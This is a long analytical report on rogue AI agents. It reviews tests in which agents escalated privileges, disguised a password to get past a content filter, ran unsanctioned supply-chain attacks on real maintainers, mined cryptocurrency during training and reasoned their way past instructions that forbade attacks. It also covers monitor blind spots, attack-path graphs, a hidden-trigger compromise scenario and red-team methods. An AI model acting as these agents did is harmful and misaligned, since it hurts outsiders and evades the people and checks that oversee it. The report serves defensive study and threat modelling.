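In the social-media test, the malicious user asked for a post containing the login details from a technical document, and falsely claimed that management had approved it. The reviewer usually refused. But the author's instructions didn't let it give up, so the two agents kept arguing, and sometimes the author persuaded the reviewer that the decision wasn't theirs to make. When MegaCorp's filter blocked the post, the reviewer stopped in most runs, but in others the agents disguised the password so that the filter no longer recognised it.

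Irregular gives no success rates for its tests. It says in its full report that the agents often refused in the backup and social-media cases. In its web summary, it reports offensive behaviour in "a meaningful fraction of runs", which could mean one run in three or one in fifty.

MegaCorp didn't enforce least privilege, contrary to Irregular's claim that it did everything right by conventional standards. An administrator's password was in the same folder as the agent's tools, and a human intruder looking for credentials would have found it too. The experiment's new finding is that an agent may go looking for credentials during a routine download.

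### Can the experiment separate the causes?

Irregular identifies four factors that seem to contribute to this behaviour:

- The agents had general-purpose tools, such as a command line, which let them attempt almost anything.
- Their instructions gave them what Irregular calls a "sense of agency", by telling them to be creative, to find a way past errors or to treat the task as urgent.
- They met security-related obstacles and cues. An "access denied" message can act as bait, and the wiki's error page also pointed to a list of past vulnerabilities.
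- In the wiki and social-media tests, agents that couldn't finish kept pushing each other to try something else.

Irregular's three tests can't separate the effects of these factors. All three included general-purpose tools, pressing instructions and a security obstacle. To measure the effect of the instructions, Irregular would have needed to run the wiki test many times with the pressing sentences and many times without them, changing nothing else. It reports no such comparison for any of the factors. The backup agent escalated its privileges while working alone, so encouragement from another agent isn't necessary. But the tests also differed in their tasks and users, so comparing them can't show how much encouragement adds.

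The four factors are still plausible, and a company could test them on its own agents fairly easily. Removing the sentences that pressure agents may lead them to finish fewer tasks, since developers include those sentences to get more tasks finished. Irregular warns that softer wording, such as telling an agent to be "creative but not malicious", isn't reliable, though it doesn't report testing this either.

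A tester could also apply the pressure deliberately. Suppose an agent had to complete all ten coding tasks to pass, but two of them were impossible. The agent could pass only by cheating. Such a test could show what an agent may do when honesty guarantees failure, but not how often agents cheat on tasks they can complete.

But companies do set impossible tasks by accident. No agent could have completed the wiki request without bypassing the wiki's access controls, and the user may not have realised this.

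According to Irregular, Anthropic showed in June 2025 that office agents based on 16 leading models could resort to blackmail or assist with corporate espionage in test scenarios. Anthropic called this behaviour agentic misalignment. Its later research examined one possible cause, training data containing examples of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Attempts to counter the effect of these examples only partly worked, and the model still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. The original study is now mainly of historical interest because its models all date from June 2025 or earlier.

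### Unrequested supply-chain attacks

AISI has better evidence about newer models, which it tested for one kind of unrequested attack, the supply-chain attack. In this kind of attack, an intruder tampers with software that the target uses instead of attacking the target directly. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed three OpenAI models in simulated hacking exercises to see whether they would try this on outsiders.

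Each exercise asked the model to break into a particular system and listed the parts of the network it was allowed to attack. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model usually started from a summary of its earlier work, in which every attempt had failed. The researchers ran each of the 100 scenarios five times. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, made up the results of every command, so nothing reached a real system.

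GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced fewer scenarios. In a typical case, Astra noticed that the target seemed to use an open-source project. It then created a false identity and offered the project's maintainer a malicious code change with a misleading description. Souly and colleagues don't believe the instructions encouraged this.

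The rates might have been higher with more time, since many runs ended while the model was still trying to set up a false account. But the researchers designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block attacks. They also gave the model a hacking task, which few companies would give an office agent. The 29.2% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an accounts agent would attack an outsider.

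Adding one sentence to the instructions made Astra much less likely to try to deliver malicious code. In the ten scenarios where it had misbehaved most during early testing, Astra went as far as trying to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. With so few runs, the true rate after the change could be anywhere between about 2% and 20%, at 95% confidence.

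In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The harness always sent the same automatic reply, telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic. A company that leaves an agent running overnight with a similar automatic reply could miss the clear warning in such a request and approve the action at the same time.

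It is hard to know how far these results apply outside a simulation. Astra often pointed out signs that its surroundings weren't real, and sometimes used them to justify an attack. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the attacks and part of the increase from one model to the next. But Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of the signs it cited didn't exist. In one case it claimed a 64-character code was one character short and therefore fake. Attacking an outsider broke the instructions whether or not the outsider was real.

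### What the models answered when asked

In July 2026, during one of AISI's own security tests, an Anthropic model called Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on a real open-source project, after stating that the people it was targeting were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined whether better information would have stopped the model.

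They went back to the point just before the attack, when the model was working from a summary of its work so far. They edited the summary to include evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some runs they let the model continue its task, this time in a simulation. In others they asked it directly whether attacking the maintainer would cause harm and whether it was in scope.

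After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked anyway in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the other six models tested this way, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, though it may have behaved better partly because it recognised that it might be in a test. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

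Mythos 5's mistakes consistently favoured continuing the attack. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for a coding assistant, although human programmers routinely use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers recorded concluded that the maintainer was simulated. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning".

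In many other attacks, the models didn't mention harm. They reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model.

### How often does it happen in ordinary work?

OpenAI has published results from a setting closer to office work, a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level three or above on OpenAI's severity scale, or about one per 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket.

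The flagged behaviour resembles what Irregular saw at MegaCorp. In one case Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another it bypassed an application's access controls and created users directly in the database. It also altered a deployment script to get around a safeguard on a live system.

At Astra's rate, a company whose agents did 1,000 similar tasks a day could expect about four such events a week. This is only a rough guide, because other companies' tasks and permissions differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI also ran the test on its own product.

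OpenAI concludes that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, whereas AISI found that Astra attacked outsiders more often than Sol. These findings can both be true because the tests used different kinds of tasks. OpenAI simulated a wide range of everyday coding tasks, most of which presumably had an acceptable solution, while AISI chose difficult hacking tasks that the model had already failed many times. Astra might overstep less than Sol in general but more when it is stuck. Even in OpenAI's simulation, Socket notes, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. A company choosing between the two models would learn more from testing them on its own difficult or impossible tasks than from either overall rate.

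Reports of individual cases add little to these rates. Irregular cites a Reddit post about a coding agent that hit an authentication barrier while trying to stop a web server in February 2026, and found another way to get full control of the machine. It also cites an Anthropic document about a model that collected login tokens from its environment, including one it had recognised as another user's. Neither case shows how many agents met a similar barrier and simply reported it.

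### ROME

*Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' own report, describes what happened with ROME, the agent that Goel cites as an insider threat. They were training it through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

During training, an agent opened a connection that could give an outside address remote access to a server, and used its developers' processors to mine cryptocurrency. The developers began investigating after a firewall raised a burst of alerts about attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. They first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder. But the alerts kept returning across several training runs, at times when the agent was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started this activity itself.

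None of this was part of the agent's tasks or needed to complete them. The developers call the actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. An action is instrumental if it serves a further aim, such as getting money to buy computing power. The developers don't identify an aim that the mining served, or discuss whether the agent could have got the idea from a file or web page it read. If someone had planted such a file or page, ROME would have been a compromised agent.

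ROME is therefore good evidence that an agent can misuse real machines in ways its developers didn't request, but it leaves the cause open.

### Misaligned goals, or a badly specified task?

Researchers can interpret this behaviour as misalignment, which means the agent has goals or priorities that its developers and owners didn't intend. They can also interpret it as the agent trying too hard to complete a task that its owners specified badly.

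The MegaCorp tests fit the second interpretation well. Taken literally, an instruction not to accept errors for any reason means that the agent should treat an antivirus warning as something to overcome. AISI's results also support this interpretation, since most of Astra's attacks in those ten scenarios disappeared when AISI added a sentence that made the scope explicit. OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents in the July incident how they could and couldn't use the internet, and AISI considers this a possible contributing cause.

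But bad instructions can't explain everything. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked after reading that it must not, and Astra sometimes attacked targets it had classified as out of scope. ROME's mining didn't help with its task. Bad instructions also don't explain why an agent interprets them so badly. Most employees told by their manager not to take no for an answer still wouldn't forge an administrator's login, because they understand that the manager didn't mean that. An agent that needs every such limit spelled out has a separate problem that came from its training.

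An agent can be misaligned without having a secret goal. Except for ROME, the agents in the recent tests were pursuing their assigned tasks, but they put too much weight on finishing them and too little on staying within the limits. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over better to answering direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, although they couldn't test this without details of the training. The evidence as a whole suggests that unclear or pressing instructions create many of the situations in which an agent might misbehave, and that the model's training affects whether it then attacks, asks or gives up.

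The difference matters for prevention because a company controls its instructions but usually not the model's training. It can state which systems are off limits, tell the agent that reporting failure is acceptable, and make sure a person answers when the agent asks for permission. If the agent still oversteps, more careful wording is unlikely to be enough. The company would have to use a different model, take away the access the agent misused, or wait for the developer to retrain the current model.

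Motivated reasoning also makes the problem harder to catch, because some monitors look for bad intentions in a model's reasoning. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor that checked only what the agent did, and to which machines, would not have this weakness.

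The cause matters much less for the damage. A server without antivirus protection is equally exposed whatever the agent's reason for turning it off. Keeping the administrator's password out of that script would have stopped the backup agent from using it either way. The damage can still differ, because an attacker would choose the most valuable data and have somewhere to send it, while a misbehaving agent tends to damage whatever is in its way. In the wiki test, for instance, the restricted information went only to the user who had asked for it.

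## How are rogue-agent scenarios modelled?

A company that runs many agents can't test every attack on each of them. Its security team can instead write down who might take over an agent and what the agent connects to, then work out how far the attacker could get. This takes less work than an experiment and can show which weaknesses to fix first, but the results depend heavily on the team's assumptions.

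### What a threat model has to state

A threat model describes an attack precisely enough for someone else to check the conclusions. For a rogue agent, it needs to state who directs the agent, what that person controls at the start, what the agent can access, what the goal is and what counts as success. The table below starts from the invoice example and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting version | Changed version | Effect of the change |
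|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs the agent | A stranger posing as a supplier | Nobody, because the agent misreads its task | Data may still leak, but nobody is waiting to use it |
| What they control | An invoice's comments field | The stored conversation history | The attacker can forge earlier messages, but must first get into the store |
| What the agent can access | Supplier records, and email to any address | Supplier records, and email to colleagues only | The data stays inside unless the attacker can also read a colleague's mail |
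| Goal | Copy suppliers' bank details | Replace one supplier's bank details | Making the agent's access read-only now stops the attack |
| What counts as success | The details reach the attacker | The agent tries to send them | An email that a filter blocks now counts as a success |

Disagreements about published tests are often about these assumptions. Phil Harris, for instance, objected that the attacker who forged the conversation history in Darktrace's test already controlled the system that stored it. In AISI's Zero Energy test, a faulty router changed the models' starting point and therefore what the result could show.

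*SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), distinguishes five kinds of attacker: someone who can only write to the agent as an ordinary user would, someone who controls content that the agent reads, a supplier of tampered components, an insider who can change the agent's configuration, and someone who has taken over an outside service that the agent relies on. The list leaves out an agent that misbehaves without an attacker.

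*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker more broadly, including other AI systems. It also points out that most work on agents as attackers would be useful even if nobody was directing the agent. It recommends separate threat models for different attackers and organisations, because a dishonest employee might use an agent to make a theft deniable, while a criminal group might want lasting access. Unlike a human intruder, an agent can try thousands of approaches in parallel, but it can't plug in a USB device or read a password in a paper notebook unless a person helps. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, which gives them an interest in more such work, though their advice on threat models is sensible regardless.

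The choice of goal also affects how alarming a result looks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun separate enablers, such as gaining administrator rights, from outcomes, such as data theft or fraud. An enabler may do no damage by itself, but a tester who counts it as a success will report a higher success rate than one who counts only outcomes, even from the same runs.

### Attack paths as a graph

After fixing their assumptions, modellers can draw the possible attacks as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). *Thinking in Graphs* (2026), a study of AI agents for security testing, credits Phillips and Swiler with introducing this approach for computer networks. A node represents a condition or privilege, such as having a database password, and an edge represents an action that takes the attacker from one node to the next. An attack path is a route through the graph.

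A graph with a node for every possible state of the network soon becomes unmanageable, because just 20 conditions that can each be true or false produce more than a million possible states. Modellers can avoid this by giving each condition its own node, as Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) do in *ATAG*. Their tool extends MulVAL, an established program that builds attack graphs from facts and rules. One fact might be that outsiders can submit invoices, and another that the accounts agent reads invoices. A rule would be that if both are true, outsiders can put text in front of the agent. The program combines such rules into chains that end at the attacker's goal.

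Gandhi and colleagues applied the tool to a trip planner and an automatic email responder. It produced multi-step paths that led to stolen data and misinformed users. The researchers had designed and carried out the attacks themselves, so the results are good evidence that the tool can represent a known attack but weak evidence that it would find a new one.

Drawing the whole path also helps a company decide which weaknesses to ignore. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of security audits for agents, argues that a weakness is a real risk only if an outsider can reach it and it leads to a security-critical operation despite the agent's guardrails. A tool that runs code unsafely may be harmless if only a fixed internal script calls it. Some modellers instead work backwards from the goal, drawing a tree of the ways to achieve it and the defences against each. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026)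 uses such trees and treats the language model as one component alongside the users, the web application and the tools.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe five reference paths for attacks on agents:

| Path | How it works | How it might look for the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt to tool | A request to the agent makes it misuse a tool | Someone who can use the agent asks it to email them the supplier list |
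| Indirect content to tool | Text that the agent reads makes it misuse a tool | An instruction hidden in an invoice triggers the same email |
| Cross-tool pivot | One tool prepares the way for another | The invoice search turns up a password, and the email tool sends it out |
| Index poisoning | Planted text enters a searchable collection and turns up in a later answer | A false payment policy enters the company's document index, and the agent follows it weeks later |
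| Multi-agent hop | A rogue agent misleads another agent | The agent tells the payments agent that a supplier has confirmed new bank details |

They claim that these paths cover most observed exploits. Their evidence is a literature review in which they selected about 40 sources for full reading from about 100 candidates. Such literature favours attacks that researchers find interesting and can demonstrate, so it's a poor guide to how often criminals use each path. The paths can also combine. For example, text in an invoice could start a cross-tool pivot that ends with a message to another agent.

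The survey also proposes a simple measure called privilege-escalation distance. This is the number of edges on the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action:

$$PED = \min_{u \in U,\ \pi \in \Pi} dist(u, \pi)$$

where *U* is the set of untrusted inputs and *Π* is the set of privileged actions. For the accounts agent, the distance from an invoice to an outgoing email is two edges, because the text enters the model and the model calls the email tool. If a person has to approve each email, the distance rises to three. But the basic measure gives every edge the same weight, so an employee who approves everything without reading it adds as much distance as one who checks carefully.

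### How far one agent can reach

On such a graph, an agent's reach is the set of nodes that an attacker can get to from the agent by following the edges. Suppose a small company has ten systems, and the accounts agent's credentials open two of them, invoices and email. An old invoice contains a password for the backup server, which accepts logins from the internet and holds copies of the data from four more systems. The agent can email this password to the attacker, so its reach is seven systems, although its permissions cover only two.

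*MemSentry* (2026), which describes a detector for poisoned memories, expresses reach as the fraction of all components that a memory entry could affect. In this example, the fraction would be 0.7. The calculation stops following edges after a fixed number of steps. If that limit is one step beyond the two systems that the agent can open, the result drops to 0.3, because the count ends at the backup server. Two teams could therefore get very different figures for the same network without either making a mistake.

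Ordinary permission lists often leave out the connections that matter most. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the agent its own node in the permission graph, which makes a confused deputy easier to spot. For example, an employee with no direct access to a colleague's calendar could still reach it through the agent, because the graph has an edge from the employee to the agent and another from the agent to the calendar.

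*Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, by the security company SpecterOps (2026), describes a similar path in Microsoft's products. An employee with few permissions may be able to reach sensitive cloud resources through an agent that runs on the credentials of the colleague who built it. This can happen even when no setting is wrong, and different teams may be responsible for the settings involved.

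BloodHound Enterprise, SpecterOps' commercial product, records which identity an agent acts as and calculates what can be reached through that identity. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) claims that an ordinary review of settings generally can't do this. SpecterOps has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the relevant facts are spread across several Microsoft systems.

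Agents can also affect each other through shared files. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) counts a connection from one agent to another whenever the first can write to something that the second can read. This definition includes routes that a list of direct messages would miss, but a connection shows only that influence is possible, not that any data has moved.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each resource a weight between 0 and 1 and each agent a damage budget. The weights allow the payroll database to count for more than the canteen menu, whereas a simple count of systems would treat them as equally important. If payroll has a weight of 0.6 and the agent has 0.5 of its budget left, the agent cannot access payroll even if its permissions cover it. This works only if software outside the agent enforces the budget before every action.

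The paper also proves that reach can't grow as one agent delegates work to the next, provided each agent passes on no more access and budget than it has. Many real systems don't meet this condition. In the malware experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, an agent without command-line access passed instructions to an agent that had it. In such a system, the first agent's reach has to include whatever the second will do when asked.

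### What Agent-BOM records

Reach describes what a rogue agent could do. After an incident, investigators also need to know what it did and why, which permissions alone can't show. An agent might delete a folder because its user asked it to or because of a planted memory, and the file system would log the same deletion either way.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, designed a graph called Agent-BOM to distinguish such cases. BOM stands for "bill of materials", a list of the components in a piece of software. One layer holds the agent's lasting parts, such as its model, tools, skills and long-term memory. The other records what happens during a task, including the text the agent received, the goal it formed, its stated reasoning and its actions. Edges connect the layers, so the graph can show that a particular memory entered the agent's context and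 led to a tool call. Other edges record messages between agents. Nodes and edges also carry security details, such as where a text came from and whether the user confirmed an action.

An audit begins with something suspicious, such as a dangerous tool call. The software traces the graph's edges back to the source and forward to the effects, then checks whether the whole path breaks a rule. In one test on OpenClaw with GPT-5, an attacker disguised a deletion command as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it to long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and deleted its own workspace. The graph connected the deletion to the original message across the two sessions.

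Li and colleagues tested Agent-BOM on four scenarios they had recreated from earlier reports of attacks. Agent-BOM reconstructed all four, but the researchers knew what to look for, and four known attacks can't show how often the method would miss a new one or raise a false alarm. It also depends on detailed records, so the graph will have gaps if a harness doesn't log how it assembled the model's input. The researchers assume that an attacker can't tamper with the records, which may not be true of an agent that can run commands on the machine where they are stored.

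The graph can't correct for stated reasoning that is misleading, as Mythos 5's was. It also can't show whether the author of a text, such as the wiki page that changed Indexer's behaviour, meant harm.

Agent-BOM includes a rule for each OWASP category. Its rule for rogue agents applies only when the fault comes from the agent's own configuration, not from injected text, and the agent spreads it to other agents. Under this rule, the hijacked accounts agent would count as goal hijacking instead.

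### A worked example

A graph can also support rough calculations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker wants the supplier database, which the accounts agent can't open. The attacker must first hijack the agent through an invoice, which works with probability 0.1. There are then two paths to the data:

| | First step | Second step | Chance that both steps work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | The agent finds a database password in an old invoice and emails it out (0.9) | The attacker logs in with it (0.8) | 0.72 |
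| Path B | The payments agent agrees to look up the data (0.5) | The data gets past the email filter (0.6) | 0.30 |

After a successful hijack, the attacker fails only if both paths fail, which has a probability of 0.28 × 0.70 = 0.196. The overall chance of reaching the data is therefore

$$0.1 \times [1 - (1 - 0.72)(1 - 0.30)] = 0.080$$

Both paths depend on the same hijack, so they are not wholly independent. Including the hijack, path A has a probability of 0.072 and path B 0.030. Combining these as if the paths were independent gives 1 − 0.928 × 0.970 = 0.100, which is too high because it allows the hijack to fail on path A and succeed on path B.

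The correct calculation still assumes that the two paths are independent after the hijack. They might not be, for example if one alert employee could stop both. Given the other figures, the overall chance is between 0.072 (if path B works only when path A does) and 0.100 (if path B works every time path A fails), however the paths are related.

Blocking path A, perhaps by removing the password, leaves a probability of 0.030, compared with 0.072 for blocking path B, so path A should be blocked first. Privilege-escalation distance would not have shown this, because the two paths are the same length.

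These figures are for one attempt. If an attacker sends 20 invoices without anyone noticing, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 81%, or about 46% with path A blocked. A small probability per attempt may therefore offer little protection if the attacker can easily try again.

A company that wants to block every path needs a cut set, which is a set of steps whose removal leaves no route to the goal. A cut set is minimal if every step in it is necessary. There are five minimal cut sets in this example:

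- the hijack
- finding the password, and the payments agent's lookup
- finding the password, and getting past the email filter
- the attacker's login, and the payments agent's lookup
- the attacker's login, and getting past the email filter

Preventing the hijack takes only one step, but it may be harder than removing the password and stopping the payments agent from answering such requests. The company can control both of those steps, while no known training makes a model ignore every planted instruction.

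### The "Order 66" analysis

Satoshi Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* applies cut sets to a much larger scenario. The scenario is a version of Order 66 from the Star Wars films, a command that turns secretly conditioned soldiers against the people they had been protecting. In Matsuoka's version, many AI agents carry a hidden destructive rule, and a later message activates it. The paper analyses existing evidence and includes no new experiment.

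Six conditions must all hold for the disaster to happen. A hidden rule is present (*I*), it survives until the attacker needs it (*D*), something triggers it (*T*), the agent has the authority to act (*A*), that authority covers a valuable target (*W*), and detection and recovery fail to contain the damage (*U*). The attack must also reach many agents, which can happen in three ways:

$$(C \wedge R_I \wedge R_T) \vee (C \wedge R_S \wedge R_T) \vee (C \wedge R_P)$$

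*C* stands for the six conditions together, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". *R<sub>I</sub>* means that the rule spreads in a widely used model or add-on, *R<sub>S</sub>* that it spreads through something like shared memory after release, and *R<sub>T</sub>* that the trigger reaches many agents. *R<sub>P</sub>* means that infected agents pass the attack to each other.

Removing any one of the six common conditions prevents the disaster, so each is a minimal cut set. A defender can also prevent it by blocking both the trigger's spread and the spread between agents (*R<sub>T</sub>* and *R<sub>P</sub>*), or all three ways of spreading the rule (*R<sub>I</sub>*, *R<sub>S</sub>* and *R<sub>P</sub>*), which are the other two minimal cut sets. Scanning new models for hidden rules would therefore not be enough, because someone could still plant a rule in shared memory afterwards.

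Some cuts are more practical than others. Proving that a model and its memory contain no hidden rule is very difficult, whereas software outside the model can reliably block an action. But a cut described as one step may take a lot of work. For example, "authority to act" covers every tool and credential the agent could use, which in the worked example would include both the password and the payments agent.

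For a company worried about a single agent, the most useful part of the analysis is probably its comparison of how much damage the same hidden rule could cause in different systems. A chat-only model has no tools, so it can't delete anything by itself. An agent in an isolated workspace can destroy that workspace, but the company can restore it from a snapshot. If agents share memory, credentials and messaging, one hidden rule could cause damage across all of them.

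Matsuoka also uses invented numbers to show when a compromise would spread. Suppose that each compromised agent in a well-connected group infects an average of 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in a more isolated group. Each compromised agent in the isolated group infects 0.45 others there and 0.55 in the connected group. Either group alone would see the infection die out, because each agent infects fewer than one other. Together, they reinfect each other, and the infection eventually grows by about 9% per generation:

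$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho(B) = 1.092$$

The growth factor *ρ(B)* is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, and the infection tends to spread if this factor is above 1. A company that checked each group separately would wrongly conclude that both were safe. The calculation applies only to the early stage of an outbreak, before defenders respond or there are no more agents to infect.

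Researchers have demonstrated many parts of the scenario separately, but Matsuoka found no public case of the whole scenario up to 5 August 2026. In a near miss in July 2025, an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, but a syntax error kept it from running. Matsuoka warns against treating evidence for each part as evidence for the whole, because a step that works alone may fail when it has to follow another. The same caution applies to smaller attack paths. The experiments on planted text and the tests on simulated networks used different agents and conditions, so multiplying their success rates wouldn't give the chance of a complete attack.

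### Missing numbers and missing paths

The probabilities in these models are rarely measured. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) collects expert estimates of the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, then multiplies them. This accounts for each step's dependence on the one before, but it assumes that every step is necessary. If an agent can try another route when one fails, the result will be too low.

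*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) compares several kinds of model. According to the paper, attack graphs become unwieldy for large systems and often need strong independence assumptions, while trees handle shared causes poorly. It uses Bayesian networks instead, which can represent a shared cause, such as the hijack in the worked example, as one node that influences both paths. This avoids the error that gave 0.100, but the modeller still has to supply the 0.1 as an input.

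Gandhi and colleagues have started a database that records published success rates for attacks on language models and the model versions involved. They built it because agents had no equivalent of the standard public list of software vulnerabilities. A published rate is better than a guess, but it may mislead a company that uses a newer model or gives its agent different tools. Invented or borrowed numbers are safer for comparing two defences than for predicting how likely an attack is. In the worked example, blocking path A is better than blocking path B whatever the chance of a hijack.

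The graph may also be wrong. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that experts usually build such models by hand, so the models scale badly and contain the experts' assumptions. Automation can help with part of this. The review describes Malcoda, which collects data from a company's security products and calculates the risk to each machine. But a tool that collects data about machines and known vulnerabilities may not record that an agent reads a particular comments field.

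Missing a path can distort a risk estimate more than getting a probability slightly wrong. Suppose the company in the worked example blocks paths A and B, so its modelled risk is zero. If a third path works 40% of the time after a hijack, the true risk is 0.04 per attempt. This is a realistic concern with the strongest AI models. AISI planted no route to the goal in Zero Energy, yet two models found one. A graph that begins with a hijack would also miss MegaCorp's wiki agents, which broke into a restricted page without any attacker.

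*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), another survey of agent security, goes further and argues that nobody can fully verify an agent's behaviour in advance. The proof uses a hypothetical agent that runs an arbitrary program and takes a forbidden action only if the program finishes. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent was safe could also tell whether any given program will finish. This is known as the halting problem, and no general method can solve it.

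A company can still limit what a particular agent can do, even though the proof rules out a perfect checker for every conceivable agent. An agent with no means of deleting files can't delete them, whatever it decides to do. Modellers should therefore draw edges for everything the agent's tools and credentials allow, not only for what they expect it to do. This will include some paths that no agent would take, but it is less likely to leave out one that matters.

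Even a careful list of an agent's tools can miss what they do in combination, as when an agent uses a page-reading tool to send data out. Matsuoka proposes a test for this in which testers make one control absolute, for instance by removing every known way to send data out, and then see whether a capable model can regain that ability by combining its remaining tools.

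## How is a red-team exercise run, and what does its result show?

A company can check whether it has mapped the attack paths correctly by attacking its own agent. The result might be 3 successes in 40 attempts, and that figure depends on both the agent's weaknesses and how the testers set up the exercise.

### Setting up the exercise

The owner of the systems has to authorise the test, since breaking into computers without permission is illegal in most countries. The agreement normally lists the systems the testers may attack and names someone who can stop the exercise. The list is harder to write for an agent because its tools may reach systems the company doesn't own. If a planted invoice makes the accounts agent email a real supplier, the testers have involved a business that never agreed to take part.

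The testers also have to choose where the attack begins. If they start from outside, they have only the access a stranger has, such as an address that accepts invoices. If they assume a compromise, they control the agent from the start and measure what they can do with it, much as AISI ended up doing in Zero Energy. A test from outside covers the whole attack, but the testers learn little about the later steps if the first one fails. Assuming a compromise avoids this problem but doesn't show how likely an attacker is to take over the agent.

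In a white-box test, the testers can read the agent's source code and configuration, while in a black-box test they can only interact with the agent. White-box testing usually finds more flaws in the same time, but it doesn't show how long an outsider would need to find them. The difference is smaller for agents built on open-source software, because attackers can read that code too.

A company's real systems contain the forgotten passwords and odd permissions that an attacker would exploit, but a test can damage those systems. A simulation is safer, but it may leave out those details, and the model may detect that it is in a simulation. A copy of the company's systems with invented data is often a reasonable compromise, provided it can't connect to anything real.

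Testers should also run the agent on the same tasks without an attack. These baseline runs show whether the agent sometimes does the harmful thing anyway. They also show whether it can do ordinary work at all, which was in doubt in Xu and colleagues' customer-relationship tests.

Finally, the testers must decide what counts as success. A program can check for concrete effects, such as a changed record or a secret arriving at the testers' server. Deciding whether a message was deceptive takes judgement, and testers often leave this to another language model. Anthropic, which used such graders to study its own test incidents, has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates from a single grader. A grader that is too strict in one condition is usually too strict in the other as well.

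### AgentXploit

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a white-box method that uses two AI agents. One of them, the Analyzer, reads the target's source code and looks for ways that text from an outsider could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command. For each possible route, it records the relevant lines of code and the conditions that must hold.

The Exploiter then tries these routes on an isolated, running copy of the target. It can use only the channels open to an attacker in the task, such as an uploaded file, and it revises the attack after each failure. A separate program checks whether the harm occurred, so neither agent can judge its own success.

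One of the flaws in the test set was in an early version of AutoGPT, an open-source agent. A function for copying code repositories accepted any secure web address from the model and added the user's GitHub name and secret key to it. Anyone who could influence the address could therefore receive the key. OpenAI's Codex opened the file containing this function but didn't report the problem, while the Analyzer connected the steps that could expose the key.

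The full test set contains 72 publicly known vulnerabilities from 12 open-source projects. Liang and colleagues ran AgentXploit and Codex three times on each one. Both used the same underlying model, and neither was given a description of the vulnerability. In the table, a direct route starts at an interface the attacker can use, and an indirect route starts in outside data that the agent later reads.

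| Average success rate | AgentXploit | Codex | Codex with the same token budget as AgentXploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 direct routes | 59.3% | 40.7% | 48.0% |
| 13 indirect routes | 59.0% | 28.2% | 38.5% |
| All 72 | 59.3% | 38.4% | 46.3% |

Finding a route was harder than using it. The Analyzer found only 71.8% of the routes, while the Exploiter succeeded 88.0% of the time when the researchers told it what the vulnerability was. A report of no flaws from AgentXploit would be little reassurance, since it failed to find and exploit about four in ten known flaws. In the one project where the researchers checked every route the Analyzer reported, two of the five were false alarms.

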